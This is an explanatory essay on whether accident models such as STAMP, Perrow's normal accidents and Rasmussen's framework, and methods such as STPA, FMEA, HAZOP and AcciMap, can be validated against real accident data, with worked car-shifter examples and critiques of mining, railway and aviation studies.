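# Testing accident models and hazard analysis methods such as STAMP against real incidents

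## What are accident models, and what would it mean to validate one?

An accident model is a general theory of how accidents happen. Investigators rely on one, often without naming it, when they decide which facts to collect after an accident and which to call causes. Engineers rely on one before anything has gone wrong, when they carry out a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. The oldest model still in common use dates from factory safety work in the 1930s. The best-known recent one is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who treats safety as a problem of control.

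Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method built on STAMP, to look for hazards in advance. Investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), also built on STAMP, to analyse accidents after they happen. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and car-making, and less so in chemical plants and refineries. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA's steps to the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

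Validating an accident model or a hazard analysis method means checking it against something outside itself, such as accidents that happened, and wide use is no substitute for that check. The check matters because a model influences what its users notice. Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, describes accident models as filters on the evidence, using the example of the American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Nobody disputes that the pilot asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach and then typed R into the flight computer. In the computer, that letter stood for a different radio beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven ways to explain the wrong entry, including a crew that skipped a cross-check, a printed chart and a computer that used different identifiers for the same beacon,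 an airline that had not trained its pilots on duplicate identifiers, and the lack of any worldwide standard for navigation databases. All seven fit the facts, so which one investigators report as "the cause" depends a good deal on the theory they brought with them.

### Model, method and single analysis

People use the phrase "validating STAMP" without separating the accident model, the method and the analysis. The model is a theory, a method is a procedure based on that theory, and an analysis is what one team produced by applying the procedure to one system on one occasion. Leveson and Thomas (2018) distinguish the model from methods in the *STPA Handbook*, where they write that STAMP "is not an analysis method" but a set of assumptions about how accidents occur.

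Each of these can be right while the others are wrong. Even if accidents do come from inadequate control, as STAMP holds, STPA could still lead analysts to miss some causes. Leveson and Thomas say that its central diagram does not typically capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components sit or how a fire spreads. A team could also use a good method badly, for instance by leaving the maintenance contractor out of the diagram.

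A false theory can also support a useful method, because any procedure that makes competent people examine a design for three weeks will probably turn something up. On one industrial project described in the handbook, the analysts spent about a quarter of their time answering "what if" questions about the system that nobody had considered before, and only a small share learning STPA and following its steps. A list of findings can't show whether STAMP led them to the right questions or whether another structured way of asking questions would have worked as well.

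Leveson complains in her 2026 paper that published comparisons often pit expert users of an older method against beginners at STPA, who then do it poorly. This is a fair objection, but a defender of any method can say the same about any bad result. A serious test therefore has to settle who counts as a competent user before the results come in.

### Five accident models

The domino model comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. It explains accidents as a chain of events in which each causes the next, like a row of five falling dominoes: a person's ancestry and social surroundings, a personal fault such as recklessness, an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. On this view, removing the middle domino, by guarding the machine or correcting the worker, prevents the injury.

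In the 1990s, the psychologist James Reason gave the field its most familiar picture of an accident, the Swiss cheese model. The slices are an organisation's defences (alarms, procedures, training, physical barriers) and the holes are weaknesses in them. Some holes are active failures, meaning slips and violations by the people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers may have created years earlier. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System), a widely used scheme for coding accident causes, is based on this model. Leveson and Thomas treat the domino and Swiss cheese models as essentially equivalent versions of a chain of failures. That seems too simple, since Reason's latent conditions include management decisions, which the domino model leaves out. Still, the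 Swiss cheese model does not explain how one slice changes another.

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which he attributed to the structure of the system. Some systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. Some are also tightly coupled, so a disturbance spreads quickly, with little slack for recovery. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their staff are. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Leveson adopted his term "system accident" for accidents that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of a single component.

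The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen attributes accidents to drift. His 1997 risk management framework arranges everyone who shapes a hazardous activity into levels, from operators through company management to regulators and government. People at every level face pressure to do more with less, and their ordinary adjustments move the whole system towards the edge of safe operation. A normal variation in someone's behaviour is then enough to set off an accident, and if that one did not, another would. Leveson illustrates this with the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal. Before a worker washing a pipe left out a safety disk, the plant had cut costs by switching off refrigeration, putting off maintenance and shrinking its workforce. Rasmussen also devised AcciMap, a method for mapping an accident's contributing factors across these levels.

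STAMP combines Rasmussen's levels with Perrow's focus on interactions and describes both in terms of control. A safe system keeps its behaviour within certain constraints (pressure stays below a limit, aircraft stay apart), and accidents happen when its controls do not enforce them. A broken valve can cause this, but it can also happen when every part does what its specification requires, as in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the lander's legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software registered a landing and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas present the older chain-of-failures model as a subset of STAMP and say that STAMP omits no causes, a strong claim that makes the theory hard to test.

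### The four steps of STPA

Consider a car with an electronic gear selector, in which a computer shifts the transmission. The designers have also let the computer shift to Park on its own, because drivers sometimes get out of a car that is still in gear and it rolls away. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Persistence of Rollaway* links one confusing electronic shifter from Fiat Chrysler to at least 266 crashes and 68 injuries. But with the new feature, the computer might command Park while the car is moving. The analysis below is invented for illustration, but engineers have analyzed similar designs. *An Integrated Approach to Requirements Development and Hazard Analysis* (Thomas, Sgueglia and colleagues, 2015) applies STPA to a generic design of this kind in two rounds of increasing detail. *Managing design changes using safety-guided design for a safety critical automotive system* (Sgueglia,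 2015) works out how to update such an analysis when the design changes.

**The first step is to define losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the stakeholders will not accept. A hazard is a state of the whole system that, together with some worst-case set of outside conditions, will lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas give examples for cars. The losses are death or serious injury, and damage to the car or to things around it. The hazards include a car that does not keep a safe distance from nearby objects (H1), one that enters a dangerous area (H2), and one that exceeds its safe operating envelope of speed and forces (H3). A wheel sensor failure does not belong on the list because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who writes it down this early will tend to overlook less obvious causes later. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, so H1 becomes the requirement that the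 car must keep a safe distance from nearby objects.

**The second step is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what. The driver is at the top, the shift computer below, and the transmission and wheels at the bottom. Commands run downwards, as when the driver selects a gear or the computer commands Park. Feedback runs upwards, reporting wheel speed, whether the driver's door is open, and which gear is engaged. The computer chooses its commands based on a process model, which is its internal record of the state of the car. A line in the diagram shows only that a channel exists, not that the command will arrive or that the feedback will be accurate.

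**The third step is to find the unsafe control actions.** Almost all commands become dangerous only in certain contexts, and an analyst using STPA goes through four ways this can happen.

| How the command can be unsafe | The command "shift to Park" | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The driver gets out on a slope with the car in Drive, and the computer does not command Park | H1, H2 |
| Given | The computer commands Park while the car is moving | H1, H3 |
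| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer commands Park only after the empty car has begun to roll | H1, H2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable if Park is a single command with no duration | none |

The handbook lists a case similar to the second row in a table for a system that holds a stationary car on its brakes, where the system "provides HOLD when vehicle is moving". Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. Even if they are, that completeness covers only the types, not the contexts, so an analyst could fill in the whole table without thinking of ice.

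The context must describe the true state of the car, not the computer's record of it. It would be a mistake at this stage to write "The computer commands Park when it wrongly registers the car as stationary", because that combines the unsafe action with one explanation of it and leaves out the others.

**The fourth step is to find the loss scenarios.** The analyst works backwards round the control loop to explain why the computer might command Park while the car is moving. The computer's hardware might fail, or its decision rule might be wrong. Or the rule might be fine but the process model wrong, because feedback was missing, late or misleading.

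*Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) has a useful notation for that last case in its analysis of automatic car door locks. MV means "the car is moving", and MV<sub>pm</sub> means "the process model shows the car as moving". The Park command is dangerous when MV is true and MV<sub>pm</sub> is false. The door-lock design relies on the assumption that a moving car has turning wheels, and a simple Park controller very likely would too. Leveson and Thomas point out that this assumption can fail in their main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes, because the wheel speed can read zero when the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still sliding.

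A driver might creep down an icy driveway with her door open to see the edge. She brakes and the wheels lock. The sensors correctly report zero speed, and the door switch correctly reports an open door. The computer is programmed to command Park when speed is zero, the door is open and the car is in gear, so the transmission locks. She lifts her foot off the brake to let the wheels turn and grip again, but the driven wheels stay locked and the car slides into the road, even though no part of it has failed.

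A loss scenario can also start from a correct command that is not carried out. For example, the computer commands Park on a slope, but the actuator jams and the car rolls away. People are controllers too. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) describes a driver who does not brake for an obstacle because he thinks the parking computer is still in charge, when it has switched itself off. For the most automated version of the system, the paper lists 72 unsafe control actions, 44 of them the driver's. That count measures how thorough the search was, not how many of the 72 would ever happen on a road.

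### The same car under FMEA and HAZOP

In FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), the analyst lists each component or process step, the ways it can fail, and the effects of each failure. For the wheel-speed sensor, one line might give "reads zero" as the failure mode and "computer may command Park while the car is moving" as the effect. In many FMEAs, the analyst then rates each line's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the ratings to rank the lines. This method finds the broken sensor quickly, but the icy driveway problem is harder to find because the sensor there works properly and has no failure to list. An analyst who listed functions instead of parts could enter "Park commanded when not wanted" and might find the problem that way.

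HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from chemical plants. A team goes through the design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "less" to each quantity. For example, "no" applied to "flow" gives "no flow". The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what its effects would be. Leveson, who is not a partisan of the older methods, calls HAZOP very powerful and notes that it covers deviations as well as failures. In the car example, "less" applied to the wheel-speed signal gives "reported speed lower than true speed". A sensor fault or a locked wheel would cause that, but the team will record the locked wheel only if someone knows from experience that wheels can lock on ice.

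Fault tree analysis brings in probabilities. The analyst starts with one unwanted event and works down through AND and OR gates to basic events. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of basic events that produces the unwanted one. If the basic events are independent, the probability of the cut set is the product of theirs. Suppose the car is in gear, and a false zero-speed signal and a false open-door signal each occur once in 10,000 trips. The chance of both together is then one in 100 million. On the driveway, however, the two signals arrive together because of the same ice, and both are true, so a correct calculation for false signals doesn't cover this case.

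An analyst could find the driveway case with any of these methods. The decisive question comes up at different points in different methods, and most directly in STPA, which requires the analyst to ask how the computer could receive this feedback while the car is moving. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA also finds more real causes in practice, but that does not follow from this example, and only side-by-side trials can confirm it.

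### CAST: the same reasoning in reverse

CAST analyses an accident that has happened, whereas STPA starts from a design and looks for accidents that might happen. Suppose the car on the driveway has hit a passing van. The investigator names the loss and the hazard, draws the control structure as it stood that day, and asks what each controller was supposed to do, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time. The computer acted as it did because it registered zero speed and an open door. The investigator then moves up the control structure, asking why the engineers who wrote the rule took wheel speed for the speed of the car, whether anyone tested the rule on ice, who approved the test programme, and whether a regulator looked at it. An investigator using the domino model might have stopped at the driver, who opened her door in a moving car.

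Leveson's worked example is the 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. An automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid from reaching the flare, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. The protective equipment had worked as designed. The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot, which is easier to understand given what they knew. They expected pressure swings during a restart, they had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and everyone at the plant believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. That had once been true, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody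 repeated the test.

This explanation is persuasive and goes well beyond "operator error", but it is a weak test of STAMP because almost any model can be made to fit one accident after the fact. The analyst already knew the outcome and worked largely from the Dutch Safety Board's report, and Leveson concedes that some of the reasons for weak management controls remain conjecture.

### Reliability and validity

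Psychologists and other test developers have long had terms for the ways a measuring instrument can be good or bad, and these terms apply to safety methods with little adjustment.

Reliability is the degree to which a method gives the same result when one analyst repeats it or several analysts use it. It is low if two trained teams analyse the Park controller separately and produce lists with little in common. High reliability doesn't prove that the results are right, since every team might forget about ice.

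A method has face validity if it looks sensible to people who know the subject. Leveson and Thomas report that sceptical engineers soon become promoters of STPA once it shows them scenarios they had missed. This is evidence of face validity but little else, because a scenario can be new and convincing and still never occur.

Content validity is how fully a method covers its subject. A hazard analysis for cars that leaves out software updates or repair shops lacks it, even if it handles the brakes well. A measure has construct validity if it tracks the theoretical quantity it is meant to measure. In STAMP, risk depends on how well controls enforce the safety constraints, so a company might score its sites on strength of control. Those scores would lack construct validity if they instead tracked how much paperwork each site had.

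Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard. One could set the loss scenarios for the Park controller beside the manufacturer's recall files and count how many of the recorded causes the analysts had listed. The list of causes treated as correct is the reference set, and the share that the analysis had listed is its coverage:

coverage = (causes in the reference set that the analysis listed) ÷ (all causes in the reference set)

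If the analysts identified 12 of 20 recorded causes, coverage is 60%. An analysis could reach 100% by listing every possible cause, so a fair score also needs to count false alarms.

Predictive validity is criterion validity measured against events that haven't happened yet. The team seals its list before the car goes on sale, and five years later somebody compares it with the accidents that have happened since. This is far more demanding than fitting an old accident, because nobody can adjust the list to match the outcome.

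### Three questions for validation

Testing whether an accident model is true requires a prediction that could fail. If Perrow is right, tightly coupled and interactively complex systems should have system accidents that better management does not remove. If Rasmussen is right, signs of drift should appear before accidents and be absent, or weaker, where no accident followed. Describing even a hundred accidents in a model's vocabulary does not test the model, because they could be described that way even if it were false.

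We can judge whether a hazard analysis method finds real hazards by its coverage, its false alarms and the agreement between analysts who use it. The theory behind the method hardly matters for this purpose. An engineer who thinks STAMP is a bad theory can still use STPA if its lists keep matching what later goes wrong. In 2014, Teikari found the practical experience with STPA very positive but wanted more independent experience.

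Whether using the method reduces harm is the question the public cares about most, and the hardest of the three to answer. An organisation can fail to act on a good list of hazards, or use it for the wrong purpose. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review concluded, as Leveson recounts, that the safety work had aimed to show that the aircraft was safe rather than to find what was dangerous in its design. Answering the question would require comparing accidents in organisations that use a method with accidents in similar organisations that do not, over enough years for rare events to show up.

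## Do accident models make predictions that accident records can refute?

Some accident models make claims that accident records could refute. Heinrich's claims are numerical, so anyone with enough injury reports can check them. Perrow and Rasmussen described the kinds of organisation in which accidents happen, and their claims are harder to check because someone first has to measure complexity or drift. STAMP is the hardest to test because it is not obvious what kind of accident would contradict it.

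### Heinrich's injury ratios

Heinrich also proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle, and many of them infer that reducing the harmless accidents at the base will reduce the major injuries at the top. Heinrich worked from about 50,000 incidents, but his data are no longer available, so nobody can repeat his count.

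Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on US mines. Mine operators must report deaths and injuries to the government, along with some dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls and fires. The data cover 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012, and include 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. For each kind of incident, Yorio and Moore asked whether a mine that had more of them in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident in the next. Their basic model was:

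log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × (number of incidents of that kind in the previous year)

Here p is the probability of at least one death, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of at least one death. Each extra incident multiplies those odds by e<sup>b</sup>, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the incidents don't help predict later deaths. If the triangle is right, the ratio should be largest for the worst injuries and fall steadily as severity decreases, down to near misses.

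| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjusting for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing medical treatment, no lost days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The top and bottom rows are where Heinrich's model predicts, but the middle two are in reverse order, and both fall almost to zero after the adjustment for hours worked. The adjustment matters because a mine with 2,000 workers will have more sprains and more deaths than a mine with ten, even if sprains don't help predict deaths.

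Yorio and Moore then sorted the mines by the total number of working days lost to injury, and this time found the pattern the triangle predicts. Compared with mines that lost no days, the odds of a death the next year were 2.55 times as high for mines that lost 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times for 17 to 100 days, and 17.34 times for more than 100. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that lost 1 to 16 days were no different from those that lost none, and the other two ratios fell to 1.75 and 2.69. The steady rise also partly reflects the choice of groups, because Yorio and Moore tried various cut-off points and kept those where the effect visibly changed.

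Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury. This seems to be a mistake. Odds ratios multiply, so the correct number is the n for which 1.08<sup>n</sup> = 6.63, which is about 25, or about 16 with the adjusted figures. Yorio and Moore conclude that there is no fixed ratio, and the raw counts don't form a triangle either. The mines reported 99,643 injuries with lost or restricted days but only 22,140 events without injury, presumably because the law requires mines to report only certain kinds of events without injury.

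So the mining records are strong evidence that Heinrich's ratio is not constant. They support a looser claim, that mines with more nonfatal incidents in one year are more likely to have a death the next. Yorio and Moore also conclude that mines can make deaths less likely by reducing these incidents. That doesn't follow from the association, because a badly run mine could have many cut fingers and many deaths for different reasons, and gloves would prevent only the cuts. But about three quarters of the events without injury were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which can kill anyone underneath, so preventing those would probably save lives.

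### Do near misses have the same causes as accidents?

Heinrich held that major injuries, minor injuries and near misses have the same causes, which safety researchers call the common cause hypothesis. Companies rely on this hypothesis when they pay people to collect and study near misses. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, complains that earlier researchers kept confusing it with Heinrich's ratio of near misses to major injuries. An industry could have exactly 300 near misses for every major injury even if the two had no causes in common.

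Wright analyzed 240 incidents from one British railway company. Seventeen had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage, and 198 were near misses. She coded them with a list of 21 possible causes, from lapses of attention to bad procedures, and assigned 750 codes in all. She compared each cause's share of the codes instead of raw counts, because a formal inquiry into a death is more thorough than a driver's confidential report and finds more causes (4.6 per incident on average, against 2.9 for near misses). If 10% of the codes for fatal and injury accidents were for fatigue, the hypothesis implies that about 10% of the near-miss codes are too.

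Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly: training, procedures, and knowledge-based errors, which are mistakes people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar situation. All three made up a larger share of the codes for deaths and injuries than of those for near misses. Wright concludes that the hypothesis has qualified support.

The theory has less support than this result suggests, because a significance test assumes there is no difference unless the data are strong evidence against that, and here "no difference" is what the theory predicts. Anything that makes differences hard to detect therefore helps the theory, including a sample of only 17 serious accidents. Wright also tightened her significance thresholds because she was making many comparisons. That is standard practice when a researcher is claiming to have found differences, but here it protected the hypothesis.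 At the ordinary 5% level, two of her four broad groups of causes would also have differed: technical causes, and the group that contains training, maintenance and communication with managers. A better test would set in advance how large a difference would matter in practice, then check whether the data rule out one that large.

The three differences Wright did find are also hard to interpret. A formal inquiry looks into training and procedures, but a driver reporting a near miss may know little about either. She lists the uneven depth of investigation among the limits of her data.

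Other results are mixed. Yorio and Moore cite a 2004 paper on British railways by Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf as evidence for shared causes, and a 1998 paper by Saloniemi and Oksanen as evidence against them. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) examined trains that passed stop signals on Dutch railways and again found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. This is encouraging, but it comes from the same industry and partly the same researchers. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) use a more demanding version of the hypothesis, in which accidents and near misses should share similar networks of factors. Two incidents could both involve fatigue and poor training, yet differ in whether the poor training contributed to the tired worker's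 mistake.

### Normal accidents in oil refineries

Perrow's theory implies that complex, tightly coupled plants should have more system accidents than simpler ones. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reports that there had been very few tests of the theory since it appeared in 1984, and presents a statistical test. Refineries are well suited to this because they all do roughly the same job but differ greatly in complexity.

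Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its reliability (p = 0.01). If resources made no difference, a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance in about one sample in a hundred. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which uses a sample of the same size from the same years, still finds a link between resources and accidental releases of hazardous substances after accounting for differences in complexity and coupling.

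The word "validated" in Wolf's title seems too strong for this result. He treats resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling, which makes sense because a refinery with spare money and staff has more slack when something goes wrong. But a richer refinery can also replace its corroded pipes sooner and train its operators better, so any accident model would lead us to expect fewer leaks there. The result may even count against Perrow, who argued that some accidents will happen however careful the staff are. If refineries can reduce releases by spending more, then good management does make a difference.

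A better test would be whether, among well-funded refineries, the complex ones still have more accidents. It would also have to exclude component failures, such as a leak from a rusty pipe, because Perrow's theory is about accidents that arise from interactions.

His claim that such accidents are inevitable is even harder to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that however long a system has gone without a normal accident, one could still happen. Even 40 years of safe operation at a plant would therefore not refute the claim.

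A safety record can count against Perrow's theory only if the theory's claim includes an accident rate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a follower of Perrow said plants of a certain type will average at least one system accident per 1,000 plant-years. If accidents occur independently at a steady rate r, the chance of seeing none in T plant-years is e<sup>−rT</sup>. If the claim were true, the chance of seeing none in 5,000 plant-years would be at most e<sup>−5</sup>, or less than 1%, so a record that long without a system accident would be strong evidence against it.

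### Rasmussen's framework and the single disaster

Rasmussen's framework is mostly qualitative, and researchers have tested it mainly by checking whether a single well-documented disaster fits it. In *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 73 broadly similar journal articles, published up to July 2018, that apply AcciMap, HFACS, CAST or another recent method to real accidents. Their description of Rasmussen's framework yields four predictions that one could check against an accident.

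| Prediction | What would count against it | What a single accident can settle |
|---|---|---|
| People at every level contribute, from government down to front-line workers | An accident to which some levels contributed nothing | It can refute "always", though not "usually" |
| Accidents have several contributing factors | An accident with only one | Very little, since any event has many conditions |
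| Poor communication and feedback between levels contributes | Feedback that was as bad, or worse, in places without accidents | Whether it was poor in this case |
| Practices drift towards the edge of safety under financial and other pressures | Steady practices before the accident, or the same drift in places without accidents | Whether drift occurred in this case |

In 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, made about 2,300 people ill and killed seven. Vicente and Christoffersen (2006) used the public inquiry's report to test Rasmussen's framework on the outbreak. Hulme and colleagues count 32 contributing factors in the resulting AcciMap, with several at each of the six levels from government to equipment. Cassano-Piche and colleagues (2009) tested the framework on BSE, the cattle disease that entered the British food supply. Their AcciMap has 46 factors, 17 of them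 at the level of regulators and associations.

Both disasters fit the first two predictions, as expected. Official inquiries into national scandals spend months examining what ministers and regulators did, so an analyst who works from the inquiry's report will find plenty to write in the top rows. Testing whether those factors mattered would require a comparison with other Ontario towns, which had the same provincial government but no outbreak. If their waterworks had drifted just as far under the same pressures, drift would be a poor explanation of why people died in Walkerton.

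Less famous accidents are in some ways a better test. Hulme and colleagues' table includes a fatal rollover of an off-road vehicle on a beach in Australia, for which the analysts found no factors at the top two levels. An AcciMap of the 2007 Grayrigg train derailment in England has 56 factors, none at the government level. If Rasmussen had claimed that every level contributes to every accident, either case would refute him, assuming the analysts had all the facts.

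In the AcciMaps that Hulme and colleagues could compare, analysts found an average of 13.4 factors at the level of physical processes and people's actions, but only 3.2 at the level of government. The review suggests that investigators may simply collect less information about the higher levels. This is quite likely, since official reports have several kinds of bias, but it makes the framework behind AcciMaps hard to refute. Its supporters can count factors found at the higher levels as evidence for it and blame the records when analysts find none.

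### Looking for links between levels in HFACS

HFACS allows a better test because analysts apply the same categories to hundreds of accidents. It has four levels, from lowest to highest: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. According to Reason, decisions made high in an organisation create the conditions for mistakes lower down. If he is right, particular failures at the upper levels should occur together with particular failures below them more often than by chance, a prediction that accident records could refute.

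Li and Harris (2006) looked for such links in 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force between 1978 and 2002, using 18 HFACS categories. As Hulme and colleagues record, they used two statistics. The chi-squared test asks whether two categories occur together more or less often than they would if they were unrelated. Goodman and Kruskal's lambda measures how much it helps to know about one category when guessing the other:

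λ = (wrong guesses without the information − wrong guesses with it) ÷ wrong guesses without it

Suppose that 50 of 100 accidents involved poor teamwork. Someone guessing blindly would be wrong 50 times. Supervision was inadequate in 40 of the accidents, and 30 of those 40 involved poor teamwork, compared with 20 of the other 60. The best guess is "poor teamwork" when supervision was inadequate and "good teamwork" otherwise, which is wrong 10 + 20 = 30 times. Lambda is (50 − 30) ÷ 50 = 0.4, so knowing about the supervision removes 40% of the errors.

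Li and Harris did find links running from organisational and supervisory failures down to pilots' errors. Others have reported similar patterns in smaller samples. For example, *Association rule mining of aircraft event causes based on the Apriori algorithm* reports that Lenné and colleagues analysed 169 accidents in Australian general aviation and found that crew violations tended to occur alongside poor crew teamwork. Another paper by Li and Harris, from 2013, uses the same 523 accidents, so it does not independently confirm the links.

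This is evidence for Reason's model, since the data might have shown no links. But the 18 categories form 68 pairs between neighbouring levels, and at the 5% threshold we should expect three or four of those to look related even if none were. The links may also come from how people coded the accidents. An investigator who believes that supervisors cause pilots' mistakes will look harder at the supervisor once he has found a mistake, and the data will then show the link he expected.

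A dataset that contains only accidents can also produce misleading correlations. Suppose a flight crashes only when the pilot is badly trained or the weather is terrible. Every well-trained pilot who crashed must then have been flying in terrible weather, so among the crashes good training will be correlated with terrible weather, even though training doesn't affect the weather. The correlation would disappear if we added the flights that landed safely. A link between poor supervision and pilot error among 523 accidents could be misleading in the same way. To show that poor supervision makes accidents more likely, one needs to know how common it is in squadrons that have few accidents.

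### Can any accident count against STAMP?

The objection to STAMP is that "control was inadequate" is true of every accident by definition. Analysts derive the safety constraints from the losses that people want to prevent. If a loss occurs, either the system violated a constraint or the analyst left one out. In both cases the controls did not prevent the loss, so the analyst can call them inadequate knowing only that the accident happened.

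STAMP can describe even an accident that most people would call bad luck. If a meteorite hits a chemical plant, an analyst can say that nobody required the plant to withstand meteorites, which is a missing constraint, and that the owners had no system for tracking them, which is missing feedback. It is hard to think of an event that could not be described this way.

A defender of STAMP can reply that it is a framework for looking at accidents, which we should judge by its usefulness, and that it was never meant to be a theory that one accident could overturn. Leveson largely argues for it on these grounds in her 2004 paper. She writes that an accident model should encourage a broad view of how accidents happen, and that the best models will help engineers learn as much as possible about all the factors involved. These are standards for a tool, and we don't fault a tool such as double-entry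 bookkeeping because it can't be false.

The reply is reasonable, but if STAMP cannot be wrong about any accident, then no number of accidents explained in its terms can show that it is right, just as a company's bankruptcy is no evidence for or against double-entry bookkeeping. Its supporters would have to stop citing successful explanations as proof and show instead that engineers prevent more harm with it than they would with another method. The comparison matters because a framework can lead people to discover a great deal and still be worse than one that costs less to use.

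The defence also leaves out part of what Leveson wrote. Besides giving the definition, her paper makes several claims about how the world works, and some of them could be false.

### What STAMP could be wrong about

The most important of these predictions is that software and growing complexity are making system accidents more common. If so, methods that search for broken parts will miss a growing share of accidents, which is much of the case for replacing them. Leveson supports the prediction with examples, such as the Mars Polar Lander and the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in which every component did what its designers had planned. These examples show that such accidents occur, but not what share of all accidents they make up or whether that share is rising.

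Researchers could test Leveson's claim by asking coders who don't know the study's purpose to review every serious accident in an industry over several decades and record whether any component failed to meet its specification. If Leveson is right, the share of accidents without a component failure should rise over time, and fastest where software has taken over the most work. If the share stayed at 5% from 1980 to 2020 while aircraft came to use many more computers, her claim would be wrong for aviation, regardless of one's view of STAMP's definition of an accident.

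The coders would need to settle what counts as a component before seeing the data, because somebody who chose the definition afterwards could get almost any answer. Leveson includes people among the components of a system, alongside machines and software. Hulme and colleagues found that skill-based errors, the slips and lapses of people doing familiar work, appeared on average in 53.5% of the accidents for which HFACS studies gave figures. If a slip is a component failure, at least half of those accidents involved one. If slips are instead put down to the design of the equipment, the share of accidents without component failure could be very high. Leveson leans towards the second view when she writes that many recent accidents blamed on operators were really due to flawed system and interface design.

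Leveson also warns that redundancy (spare copies of a component in case one fails) does little against software errors and may make things worse by adding complexity. Her evidence includes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the system that managed the redundancy, and the simpler control software worked perfectly. But this is only one aircraft. If similar aircraft with duplicated software had fewer software-related incidents than those without, she would be wrong about that kind of system.

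Rasmussen's claim that a different event would have triggered the accident anyway, which Leveson adopts, is testable too. She points out that Bhopal had a similar leak the year before the disaster, with much less serious consequences. Nobody can rerun Bhopal with the missing safety disk in place, but one could take many plants that have had a first serious incident and compare those that repaired only the immediate trigger with those that changed how they manage maintenance, staffing and oversight. If Leveson is right, the first group should have serious incidents more often afterwards, from causes that look unrelated to the original one. If the two groups did equally well, repairing the trigger would have been good enough.

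A fourth claim in the paper is that management's commitment to safety, together with the basic safety culture of the organisation or industry, is the most important factor in whether accidents occur. Leveson says that studies have found this. Researchers can test the claim as long as they measure commitment before accidents happen, because a company will look uncommitted to anyone who assesses it after a serious accident.

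None of these tests would decide whether STAMP as a whole is true. If software turned out not to have increased system accidents, an engineer could still find it helpful to draw control structures. But the result would weaken the main argument people give for switching to STAMP, which is that older methods are out of date.

### Why sorting accidents into STAMP's categories is not a test

Most existing research instead sorts the contents of accident reports into STAMP's categories, such as missing constraints, poorly executed commands, missing feedback and mistaken mental models. Of the 73 articles that Hulme and colleagues reviewed, 43 used HFACS, 20 used AcciMap, six used CAST, which is based on STAMP, and four used FRAM, which examines how variations in everyday work combine. The review left out books, conference papers and industry reports, so it understates how much people have used STAMP,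 but six journal articles in the 14 years after the model appeared is still a small base.

The six studies cover a train collision in China, a helicopter crash off Greece, an accident in the oil and gas industry, a fire in an American missile silo, the capsizing of the South Korean ferry Sewol, and a medication error in Britain. Analysts found between 14 and 71 control flaws in each accident, and the average was 49. The evidence varies in quality. The study of the train collision, which has the highest count, took its facts from a web page that anyone could edit.

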